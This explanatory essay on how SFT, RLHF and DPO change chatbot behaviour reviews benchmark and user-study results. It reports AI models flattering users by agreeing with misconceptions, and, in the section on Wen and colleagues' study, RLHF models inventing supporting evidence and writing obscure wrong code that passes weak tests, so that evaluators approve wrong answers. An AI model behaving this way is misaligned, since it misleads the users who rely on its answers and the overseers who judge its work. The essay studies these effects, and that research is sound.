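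The team then had the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 score several possible replies to each of a set of common misconceptions. It scored a well-written reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with a good explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher almost half the time. Human raters also sometimes preferred convincing agreement to the truth, particularly on difficult subjects where they couldn't easily check.

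Reinforcement learning can magnify a small preference for agreement, as it does a small preference for length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when this happens. Roughly, training pushes a model towards agreement if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't. Suppose an SFT model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 percent of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.1 points higher, enough to win only 52.5 percent of comparisons. With Singhal and colleagues' drift penalty, full optimisation would multiply the odds of agreeing by e^(0.1/0.04), or about 12, raising the share of agreeing answers from 20 to 75 percent. If the truthful answers scored 0.1 points higher instead, that share would fall to about 2 percent.

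That may be why the stage's effect varies. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

The people who vote may be poor judges of sycophancy because they are its targets. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, so the sycophantic replies would have won a preference test. Released products have had this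 problem too. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

### When style is part of the answer

Still, people are entitled to care about style. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps than as a paragraph. Someone who asks for an apology to a customer is asking for tone, and requests for new text were common among InstructGPT's customers. If style matters, even the 96 percent loss for sarcasm looks less like a fault in the judge. Feuer and colleagues call sarcasm a minor violation of helpfulness, but a company whose chatbot insulted its customers would probably disagree. LMSYS itself grants that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says.

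I would count as a real gain only what the user could still want after learning the facts. The baker who learns that the confident diagnosis was wrong has no use for the confidence, but the numbered steps were useful if they were right.

 

The style-control coefficient for lists combines the votes of people swayed by a tidy look, the votes of people the list helped, and any tendency of better answers to contain lists, so style control can't remove one effect without the others. As an example of how style can go with quality, LMSYS notes that a worked chain of reasoning makes an answer both longer and more often correct. Arena raises the same concern about its sentiment correction, because a positive tone may go with better answers. Each coefficient is also an average over every kind of prompt, so headings get the same adjustment in a travel plan as in a condolence letter.

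Suppose a preference-trained model beats its SFT version 73 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.0, and the regression assigns 0.4 of that to style. The adjusted win rate is logistic(0.6), or 65 percent. If half of the style effect came from layout that made the answers easier to use, that half should count toward the stage's gain, and the fair win rate is logistic(0.8), or 69 percent. As with the length correction, the raw rate then overstates the stage's contribution and the adjusted rate understates it.

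The true rate could be lower than both, however, because the adjusted rate still includes any votes the preference-trained model gained by agreeing with users.

LMSYS proposed randomised trials as the next step. Researchers could show voters the same answer with or without its headings and lists, chosen at random, to measure the appeal of layout separately from the quality of the content. An easier way to test what a training stage added is to instruct the SFT model to use the preference-trained model's layout and tone, then run the comparison again. If the preference-trained model's lead shrinks, a prompt could have produced the part that disappeared.

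## Academic benchmarks before and after preference training

Academic benchmarks avoid most of the biases of human and LLM judges, because a program compares each answer with a key and gives no credit for headings, praise or a confident tone. If preference training improves more than a chatbot's manner, some of the improvement should appear in benchmark scores. The gain is small on most benchmarks, and some scores fall. These results may mean that preference training added little, or that the benchmarks don't measure what it added.

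### Three models before and after DPO

Feuer and colleagues report the clearest stage-by-stage result. They combined 19 existing tests, with about 152,000 questions in total, into SOS-Bench and sorted them into three groups. World knowledge covers academic subjects, mathematics, reasoning and coding. Instruction following covers requests that a program can check, such as a word limit. Safety covers harmful requests, stereotypes and toxic language.

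The study started with three SFT versions of Llama 3 8B, each tuned on a different dataset, and trained each one with DPO on about 60,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It then tested all six models on SOS-Bench and on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM as the judge. The last column shows the Arena-Hard-Auto win rates.

| SFT dataset | Stage | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judged win rate |
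|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| | SFT + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| | SFT + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| | SFT + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the judged win rate for all three models and more than doubled it for Magpie. World knowledge scores fell for all three, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. That group has 22,550 questions and a margin of error of half a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the two larger drops. Instruction following has only 740 questions and a margin of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain all three changes, including Magpie's rise from 36.6 to 38.5. Safety improved by 5 points for Magpie and by less than 1 point for the others.

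Even before DPO, the judged win rate ranks the models differently from the other scores. Of the three SFT models, the one trained on the Tülu mix has the best score in all three groups of checkable benchmarks but the lowest win rate. The Magpie model has the highest win rate and the worst scores for instruction following and safety.

Feuer and colleagues caution that they tested only small models and used one preference dataset, but they applied five preference methods, including DPO, to the UltraChat model. All five raised the judged win rate, but none beat the SFT model in all three checkable groups. ORPO came closest, slightly raising world knowledge and instruction following but lowering safety from 47.9 to 43.1. The size of the judged gains is uncertain because the paper gives the UltraChat model a starting win rate of 9.2 in one table and 4.4 in another.

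The researchers found that SFT produced larger gains than preference training, and that the SFT gains grew with the amount of data. Instruction following improved most. Dataset size predicted scores better than the method of choosing examples, which contradicts LIMA's case for using 1,000 excellent ones. The variety of examples also mattered. Tuning on 400,000 maths examples from MetaMath gave a maths score of 3.3, compared with 10.7 after tuning on Bagel, a broad mix of 4 million examples.

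These datasets come from different makers and differ in more than size, so the trend is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the amount of data. The three SFT models in the table don't follow the trend. The Tülu model did better than the Magpie model in every group that could be checked, although the Tülu mix has 330,000 examples and Magpie has 450,000.

### Exam scores of larger models

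OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after tuning. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

Individual exam scores changed in both directions, which the average does not show. Scores rose from 57.5 to 67.5 percent on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and from 51.7 to 63.3 percent on a chemistry olympiad paper. SAT mathematics fell from 91.4 to 86.2 percent and SAT writing from 90.9 to 84.1 percent. Some of this is probably noise, because exams are short. For example, the two biology scores, 98.3 and 96.7 percent, are what 59 and 58 correct answers out of 60 would give, a difference of one question.

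OpenAI left out the written answers because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The comparison is also between the base model and the finished one, so the difference includes the effect of any SFT in between.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF's effect on accuracy depends on model size. Their smaller models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt held only the question, and did as well as before when it also held worked examples. If only small models lose accuracy, the drops that Feuer and colleagues measured at 8 billion parameters are weak evidence about large commercial chatbots.

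OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter models complicate that explanation, because PPO lowered their accuracy on several tests. The table gives the scores Ouyang and colleagues published for each kind of model when prompts included worked examples. In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage. In HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible continuation of a text, and in RTE, it judges whether one statement follows from another. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation.

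| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last column is InstructGPT, the version whose PPO training included ordinary text prediction. Its training objective was, on average over answers y and passages x from the pretraining data,

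r(y) − β · ln( p(y) / p_SFT(y) ) + γ · ln p(x)

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary RLHF. The third is the pretraining objective, and γ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues found that γ = 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. Adding the third term doubled the training time.

A larger drift penalty did not have the same effect. When the researchers raised β to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured drift from GPT-3 itself, the benchmark losses remained and the reward fell. The penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it may do little to preserve skills that those prompts rarely require.

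The repair was incomplete on DROP, where InstructGPT scored 15.2 without worked examples, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. SFT alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so nearly all of the loss came before preference training.

### Why a better chatbot can get the same score

Benchmark designers often put worked examples in the prompt, and these draw out much of what a base model knows. On a test that asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, for example, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 59 percent without examples and 84 percent with them. After SFT it scored 87 and 91 percent, so SFT added 28 points without examples and 7 with them. The same mechanism would explain why Anthropic's larger RLHF models gained only on prompts without examples.

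Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The baker with the dense loaf types a plain question, so her gain from SFT is closer to the 28 points. A developer who can write examples into a product's prompt gets most of that gain without any tuning, so SFT adds closer to 7 points for that developer.

Multiple-choice scoring also ignores how a model writes. In a common version, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the options A, B, C and D and counts the most probable one as its answer. Suppose a question asks which gas makes dough rise, and the SFT model gives carbon dioxide a probability of 70 percent. If preference training lowered that to 60 percent and also taught the model to explain fermentation clearly, the score would be the same.

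People who mark written answers see a much larger difference between base and tuned models. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) used human markers to grade answers to 236 questions in literary and linguistic analysis. On the 222 questions also used in a second evaluation, the base version of DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, scored 2.7 percent and the tuned version 40.5 percent. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave them 7.9 and 34.6 percent, a gap about 11 points narrower. The base and tuned models had different prompts and output limits, so training doesn't account for the whole gap, and the comparison covers all the tuning stages together.

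Some benchmarks do penalise writing style. DROP scores the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the reference. One of its questions asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The 25 to 44 age group had the second most people" is right. Leaving out articles, though, only three of its nine words match, so its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, and the usual formula gives

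F1 = 2 · (1/3) · 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

A chatbot's benchmark score could halve because it has learned to answer in full sentences, without it losing any ability. Nobody has measured how much of InstructGPT's loss on DROP came from this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat every lower score as lost ability.

Preference data are another reason that scores on knowledge tests can stay flat after preference training, because the comparisons rarely depend on knowledge. When a rater compares two correct answers to a baker's question about bread and prefers the clearer one, the model learns about clarity but not about bread. When one answer is wrong, the comparison teaches correctness only if the rater notices the error, and LLM judges tend to be lenient towards errors in otherwise attractive answers. The RLHF and DPO objectives don't require the preferred answer to be true.

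A score can also fall because further training changes the parameters that hold what the model learned earlier. An OpenAI experiment fits this explanation. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT for twice as many episodes, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and slowly fell to slightly below them. The recovery after the researchers mixed in ordinary text is also consistent with this, although that text might also have preserved the terse answering style that these tests reward.

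Most benchmarks test things that users rarely ask for. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of the customer prompts that OpenAI's contractors sorted, while writing new text and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Ouyang and colleagues give this as one reason why contractors preferred InstructGPT to the versions of GPT-3 tuned on academic tasks.

This mismatch may also help explain why HELM and LiveBench agreed far more with each other than with Chatbot Arena's votes. Voters also reward style, so the disagreement doesn't measure how much usefulness the benchmarks miss.

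### Stage-by-stage scores from open recipes

Few companies publish a model after each training stage, but some open projects do. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a recipe that takes Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Tulu team released the model from every stage at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so anyone can run a new benchmark on each one.

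*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, lists similar series for two generations of OLMo, an open American model family, and for Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss one. OLMo 2 went through DPO before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning first. Separating the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning requires a base model, a model with only SFT, one with only reinforcement learning, and one with both. OLMo 3 has the first three, including a version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, but its line with both stages also had DPO in between.

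*OLMoE* (2024) gives scores by stage for two earlier OLMo models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, GSM8K has school maths problems, BBH has reasoning puzzles and HumanEval has programming tasks. IFEval gives the model instructions, and a program can check whether it followed them. AlpacaEval is the judged leaderboard, here in its original version without the length correction.

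| Benchmark | 1B base | 1B SFT | 1B DPO | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.0 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| BBH | 22.5 | 27.2 | 30.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| HumanEval | 16.0 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 32.3 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| IFEval | 20.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| AlpacaEval | – | 41.5 | 50.9 | – | 70.9 | 83.5 |

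SFT doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions and improved its programming. DPO then raised the judged win rate by almost 13 points but lowered every other score in the table, most steeply in school maths and reasoning puzzles. Those are the only two tests in the table that put worked examples in the prompt and expect an exact answer. A model that replies in a chatty style instead of copying the pattern of the examples could fail them without having become much worse at maths, so the drop in the maths score from 25 to 9 probably overstates the lost ability.

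The smaller model lost almost nothing from DPO, the reverse of what Anthropic saw. Its base version scored 25.0 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options, and SFT raised it to 36.0. SFT on a modest dataset is unlikely to have taught the model the academic subjects, so the gain probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

*7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model that went through Tülu 3's SFT and DPO stages. With worked examples in the prompt, DPO raised HellaSwag from 83.4 to 87.2 and a set of hard science questions from 60.1 to 64.8, but lowered MMLU from 60.6 to 58.4. The average over four tests rose by 1.2 points. Judging DPO by HellaSwag alone would have led to the opposite conclusion from judging it by MMLU alone.

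Different phases of pretraining can affect benchmark scores differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores for a 7-billion-parameter base model after each of three phases. After 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the model scored 23.5 on a group of maths tests and 62.3 on MMLU. After midtraining on about 0.1 trillion more tokens of selected text, rich in science and mathematics, it scored 59.8 and 66.9. A last phase, which prepared the model for longer inputs, lowered the maths score to 54.4.

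Less than 2 percent of the tokens therefore raised the maths score by 36 points, far more than DPO moved any score in the studies above. Most of that gain came from a late change in the data, which resembles tuning more than it resembles a larger training run. If an analysis starts from the finished base model, the whole gain counts as pretraining, and a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of scale.

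### Scores that do rise

Preference training can raise a benchmark score when the preferences and the benchmark concern the same behaviour. The clearest example in InstructGPT is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When the prompt included a few sample questions and answers, GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer 25 percent of the time, the SFT model 27 percent and the PPO model 75 percent. About half of the SFT model's answers were true, but many of them were uninformative.

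That jump came from preference training, though its size depends on the test. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the samples with an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the PPO model scored only 38 percent. Specially trained models graded these answers because TruthfulQA has no simple answer key. Human evaluators found improvements that the researchers call small but significant.

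Bai and colleagues also report that RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness improved programming test results in models that had first had extra training on code. They suppose the gain came from better instruction following in general, since the raters had not been comparing programs.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) compares how several kinds of tuning affect whether a model follows a document in the prompt when the document contradicts what the model remembers. A chatbot needs to do this when a company gives it an updated price list. Gupta and Gupta found 1,089 facts that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model knew and gave the model passages that contradicted them. Before the tuning, 56 percent of the answers that matched either the passage or the model's memory matched the passage.

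From that model they trained nine versions, repeating the training four times for several of them to average out luck. DPO on preference pairs raised the share by 9.2 points, and SFT on conflicting passages raised it by 6.3. GRPO, with a reward for correct answers to ordinary questions, raised it by 0.6 points, which chance could explain. The same GRPO training raised the score on HotpotQA, a set of ordinary questions with supporting passages, from 44 to 56. DPO did not change the HotpotQA score, except at 3 billion parameters, where it lowered the score by 3 points. Each form of training improved the score that was closest to what it rewarded.

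DPO's lead over SFT was far larger on ConFiQA, the dataset from which its preference pairs came. DPO raised the share there from 59 to 96 percent, and it gained between 36 and 60 points on all five models tested. But one of the SFT versions reached 90 percent on the same test without training on its data, though only 52 of its answers counted. DPO also trained on 4,500 pairs, while SFT trained on 1,500 examples. Gupta and Gupta present their results as a comparison of complete recipes, and the experiment can't show how much of the lead came from the preferences themselves.

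The same experiment suggests that DPO strengthened an ability the model already had. Before DPO, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations when it followed the passage and when it followed its memory, and took the difference. Adding that difference to the starting model's activations as it wrote recovered 35 percent of DPO's gain without any further training. The starting model had already had instruction tuning, so the ability could have come from pretraining or from an earlier tuning stage.

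On reasoning tasks with checkable answers, preference training has done more to make models reliable than to widen the range of problems they can solve. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models to translate a problem into logical statements, pass them to a solver (a program that determines whether all the statements can be true together) and use its output to reach an answer. SFT used successful attempts by a teacher model. DPO used pairs in which the preferred attempt had the right answer and sound logical support, and the rejected one was wrong or poorly supported. These preferences depended on correctness, unlike those of most chatbot raters.

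The researchers gave each model four attempts at each of 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks.

| Model | Stage | Average attempt correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Start | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| | SFT + DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 27B | Start | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| | SFT + DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

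For the smallest model, DPO raised the share of problems solved on all four attempts by 2.5 percentage points, but the share solved at least once by only 0.3. The SFT and DPO versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, DPO alone solved another 25, and SFT alone another 8. A benchmark that keeps the best of several attempts would show almost no effect, but a user who asks once benefits from the extra consistency. The starting models score high on the at-least-once measure partly because many of the questions are multiple choice, and four attempts allow four guesses.

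Ganguly and colleagues also ran a comparison that most studies of preference training omit. They gave the 4-billion-parameter SFT model additional SFT with the same amount of compute as DPO, and tested both on five harder benchmarks with 200 problems each. The share of problems solved on all four attempts was 40.9 percent after the original SFT, 43.9 after DPO and 44.0 after the additional SFT. DPO had a small lead in the average share solved per attempt, 60.3 percent against 59.1. On this test, more demonstrations improved reliability about as much as DPO did. That supports Christiano's side of the argument about RLHF, though only for a small model, on problems where a program can easily select good demonstrations.

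Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can raise benchmark scores most directly, because the reward and the benchmark check the same thing. It raised Fisher-R1's accuracy in writing and running statistical code. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses a controlled arithmetic experiment to show where such gains can come from. The experiment replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model couldn't rely on arithmetic it already knew. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

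The researchers wrote solutions in two styles. Forward solutions apply the steps in order, which suits problems that ask for the result. Backward solutions undo the steps, starting with the last, which suits problems that ask for the starting number. They used SFT to train one model on forward solutions only, another on backward solutions only, and a third on a random mixture of both. All three solved about 80 percent of problems with two to five steps.

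Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on harder problems of six to nine steps, rewarding each correct final answer. The forward model levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward model at about 50, but the mixed model reached at least 95 percent. After SFT, the mixed model had picked a style at random, and reinforcement learning taught it to match the style to the problem. The researchers saw no new way of solving problems emerge during this stage.

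The same reinforcement learning improved the mixed model far more than the other two, although their SFT scores had been just as high. The difference came from the variety of solutions in the SFT data, which the benchmark score after SFT did not reflect. In a table of scores by stage, the mixed model's final improvement would therefore appear to come from reinforcement learning alone.

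## Experiments that measure whether users get the right result

Benchmarks test the model alone, but a user has to write a question, decide whether to believe the reply and then act on it, and can go wrong at each step even if the model can answer correctly. Experiments on task success therefore include people. In some, people judge whether a model's answer is right. In others, they use the model to solve a problem, such as a quiz or a programming exercise. The researchers know the correct result in advance, so they can check what people ended up with instead of asking how much they liked the answer. They can credit a gain to one training stage only if they compare the model before and after that stage, on the same problems, with people who don't know which version they have.

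### RLHF with an answer key

Wen, Zhong and colleagues made that comparison for the RLHF step in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They worried that RLHF might teach a model to make wrong answers look right, because the reward imitates the judgments of people who miss some errors when they are short of time.

The team chose two tasks with answer keys. The reading task used questions from the QuALITY dataset, each about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average.

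Both models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on 531 example answers with arguments, and a DeepSeek programming model on 2,148 correct programs. They then trained each SFT model further with PPO. For the reading task they used two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments on that task, and a more general one learned from 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly write two or three simple tests themselves. Passing the two tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) about as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

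The team sampled 250 questions for each task and hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers for one task and 10 student programmers for the other. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50 percent confident that it was right.

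| Experiment | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of the same task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely rose in any of them.

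The last column is the false-positive rate. For every 100 programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators approved about 30 of the SFT model's programs and 48 of the RLHF model's. Wen and colleagues computed the rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a difference in how often the versions were right can't explain the increase. Each experiment's rates rest on roughly 100 questions, because the team chose 200 of the 250 questions so that both versions were right on half and both were wrong on the other half. They reweighted the other results to correct for this selection.

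The published figures also reveal which answers the extra approval went to. Call R the share of all answers that are right and approved, W the share that are wrong and approved, and c the share that are right. Then

approval = R + W

error rate = W + (c − R)

because evaluators err by approving a wrong answer or by failing to approve a right one. If c stays the same, adding and subtracting the two lines gives

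change in W = ½ · (change in approval + change in error rate)

change in R = ½ · (change in approval − change in error rate)

For programming, approved wrong programs rose by 14.4 points and approved right ones did not change, so practically all of the added approval went to wrong programs. With the Arena reward, approved wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and approved right ones by 1.0. With the reward from judgments of the same task, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right ones fell by 4.8. A one-point rise in correctness would change each of these numbers by only half a point. A developer who measured only approval would have credited RLHF with a gain of 6 to 14 points.

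### How the wrong answers passed

Evaluators' written comments suggest how this happened. In the reading task, the SFT model often invented quotations unrelated to its answer, or argued for one option and then the other, and evaluators noticed. The RLHF model also invented evidence, but its evidence supported the answer and its argument stayed consistent.

In programming, the RLHF model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the evaluator approved an RLHF program that passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests but caught the error in an SFT program that passed 58.3 percent.

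Error rates rose for 71 percent and 76 percent of the readers in the two reading experiments and for 90 percent of the programmers, so a few gullible or careless evaluators don't explain the result. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the RLHF programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

To test whether the reward had caused the problem, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct option and the programming model only for passing all the tests. On 160 of the original questions, correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Evaluators also approved wrong answers far less often than after the original training. In the reading task, the training had not rewarded good explanations, and many evaluators chose "unsure".

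An approval test would therefore have ranked the two kinds of training in the wrong order. Reinforcement learning with an imperfect reward raised approval but not correctness, while the same algorithm with an accurate reward raised correctness with little or no gain in approval.

### How far to trust the experiment

Evaluators had three minutes to judge answers about a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Even before RLHF, they were wrong about more than 40 percent of answers, compared with about half for random guessing. People who can hardly check an answer have to judge the argument, so the time limit makes the effect of persuasive writing unusually large. Wen and colleagues reply that the anonymous visitors whose votes developers use often spend only about a minute. That is a fair point about preference tests, but a user with a real stake in the answer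 may take longer.

The models may also have had little chance to improve at reading. The researchers' list of training data shows the input for the reading task as the question and answer options, without the passage. If so, the model couldn't look up the answer and the reward model couldn't check quotations, so training could improve the argument much more easily than the choice of answer. Correctness did rise when the reward was accurate, so some improvement was possible, perhaps because the wording of the options sometimes reveals the answer.

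The programming experiment resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with a checker that tests too little. It had no reward model, so it isn't RLHF in the usual sense. It is good evidence that training with a weak checker can teach a model to satisfy weak checks, but it can't show what a reward model trained on human preferences would have done.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that much of the result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the three experiments, retrained the models and found no evidence for the original claims, but they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They still accept the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to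 mislead people.

Their criticism casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on the method. The gap between approval and correctness is real for these models, but 6 to 14 points is a poor estimate of how much of a commercial chatbot's apparent gain is false. Models with 7 billion parameters, tuned on a few thousand examples, may also have had fewer ways than a large model to earn reward by improving their answers.

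Checking whether the model's output is correct can also understate its usefulness, because people can repair a wrong answer. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, showed professional programmers code from five models alongside a correct solution. Of the 213 pieces of code that failed their tests, the programmers rated 42 percent at least "somewhat useful" as a starting point. One program for counting even and odd digits failed only because it mishandled negative numbers, and a short addition would fix it. The ratings followed the effort a repair would take (correlation 0.94) more closely than they followed perceived accuracy (0.87).

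The 42 percent would probably be different in ordinary use, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many cases in which the tests and the similarity to the correct solution gave conflicting results. The programmers also estimated the effort without finishing the programs. Researchers have to let people work with a wrong answer to find out whether it helps.

### Working with a base model and a tuned one

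In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) measured whether users got the right result with four models from before ChatGPT, using a framework they call HALIE. Two were base models: Davinci, the original GPT-3, and Jumbo, from AI21 Labs. TextDavinci (text-davinci-001) was an instruction-tuned version of Davinci, and TextBabbage was a much smaller tuned model. OpenAI tuned TextDavinci and TextBabbage in the same way as text-davinci-002, so comparing Davinci with TextDavinci measures the effect of SFT with some human selection, not RLHF with PPO.

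Crowdworkers used the models for five tasks: chatting about everyday social situations, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, solving crossword puzzles, correcting summaries of news articles and writing metaphors. Afterwards they rated the model. The researchers also had the correct answers for the quiz and the crossword, and they hired outside raters for the summaries and the metaphors.

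| Task | Measure | Davinci (base) | TextDavinci (tuned) | TextBabbage (small, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Users' rating of helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.52 | 4.60 | 3.84 |
| | Users' correct answers | 48% | 69% | 52% |
| Crossword | Users' rating of helpfulness, out of 5 | 1.92 | 3.14 | 2.27 |
| | Users' correct letters | 55% | 63% | 47% |
| Summaries | Users' rating of helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.80 | 4.20 | 3.40 |
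| | Consistent with the article, outside raters | 57% | 65% | 89% |
| Metaphors | Users' rating of helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.21 | 3.64 |
| | Overall quality, outside raters | 88% | 78% | 78% |

The quiz provides the best evidence that tuning helped people reach the right result. Users with TextDavinci scored 21 percentage points higher than users with Davinci, a difference about six times its standard error. They also needed fewer queries, 1.78 per question compared with 2.66. The 342 participants could not use a search engine, and each had help from only one model.

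The base model's users partly made up for the missing tuning by learning how to write for it. One of them found that typing the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", worked better than asking a question. SFT makes this trick unnecessary, so users who already know it gain less from tuning. A test with practised users could therefore measure a smaller gain than a test with beginners.

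In the crosswords, users' helpfulness ratings often did not match their results. On every puzzle, TextDavinci's users rated it far more helpful than Davinci's users rated Davinci, but they got significantly more letters right on only one of the five. On another, users of both tuned models did worse than the other users. TextBabbage was rated more helpful than either base model, although its users filled in the fewest correct letters. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident errors made the tuned models seem more helpful than they were. For example, when asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage wrongly named the United States.

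InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter version won more preference votes than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In HALIE, people also rated a small tuned model, TextBabbage, as more helpful than the large base model Davinci in both the quiz and the crosswords, but its users' results were at best about as good. TextBabbage's users scored 52 percent on the quiz and Davinci's scored 48 percent, which is within the margin of error. In the crosswords, the share of letters they got right was 8 percentage points lower than for Davinci's users, though chance could explain that difference too.

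For summaries, users and outside raters disagreed about which model was best. Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful and edited its summaries the least, by about 12 words compared with 14 for Davinci and 16 for TextBabbage. Outside raters found TextBabbage's summaries the most accurate and relevant. TextBabbage mostly copied stretches of the article, so it made few errors but left users more to rewrite. For metaphors, outside raters preferred the sentences people had written with Davinci, while users were slightly more satisfied with TextDavinci. With only 32 writers, the differences between models were not statistically significant in either group's scores.

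Users' ratings of different qualities could also favor different models. In the conversations about social situations, people rated TextDavinci's replies as more sensible and more human than Davinci's, but less specific to what they had said. When Lee and colleagues gave the two models the message "I have a cat", all five of TextDavinci's sample replies asked for the cat's name, while Davinci's varied and included one that made no sense. People were equally inclined to keep talking with either model.

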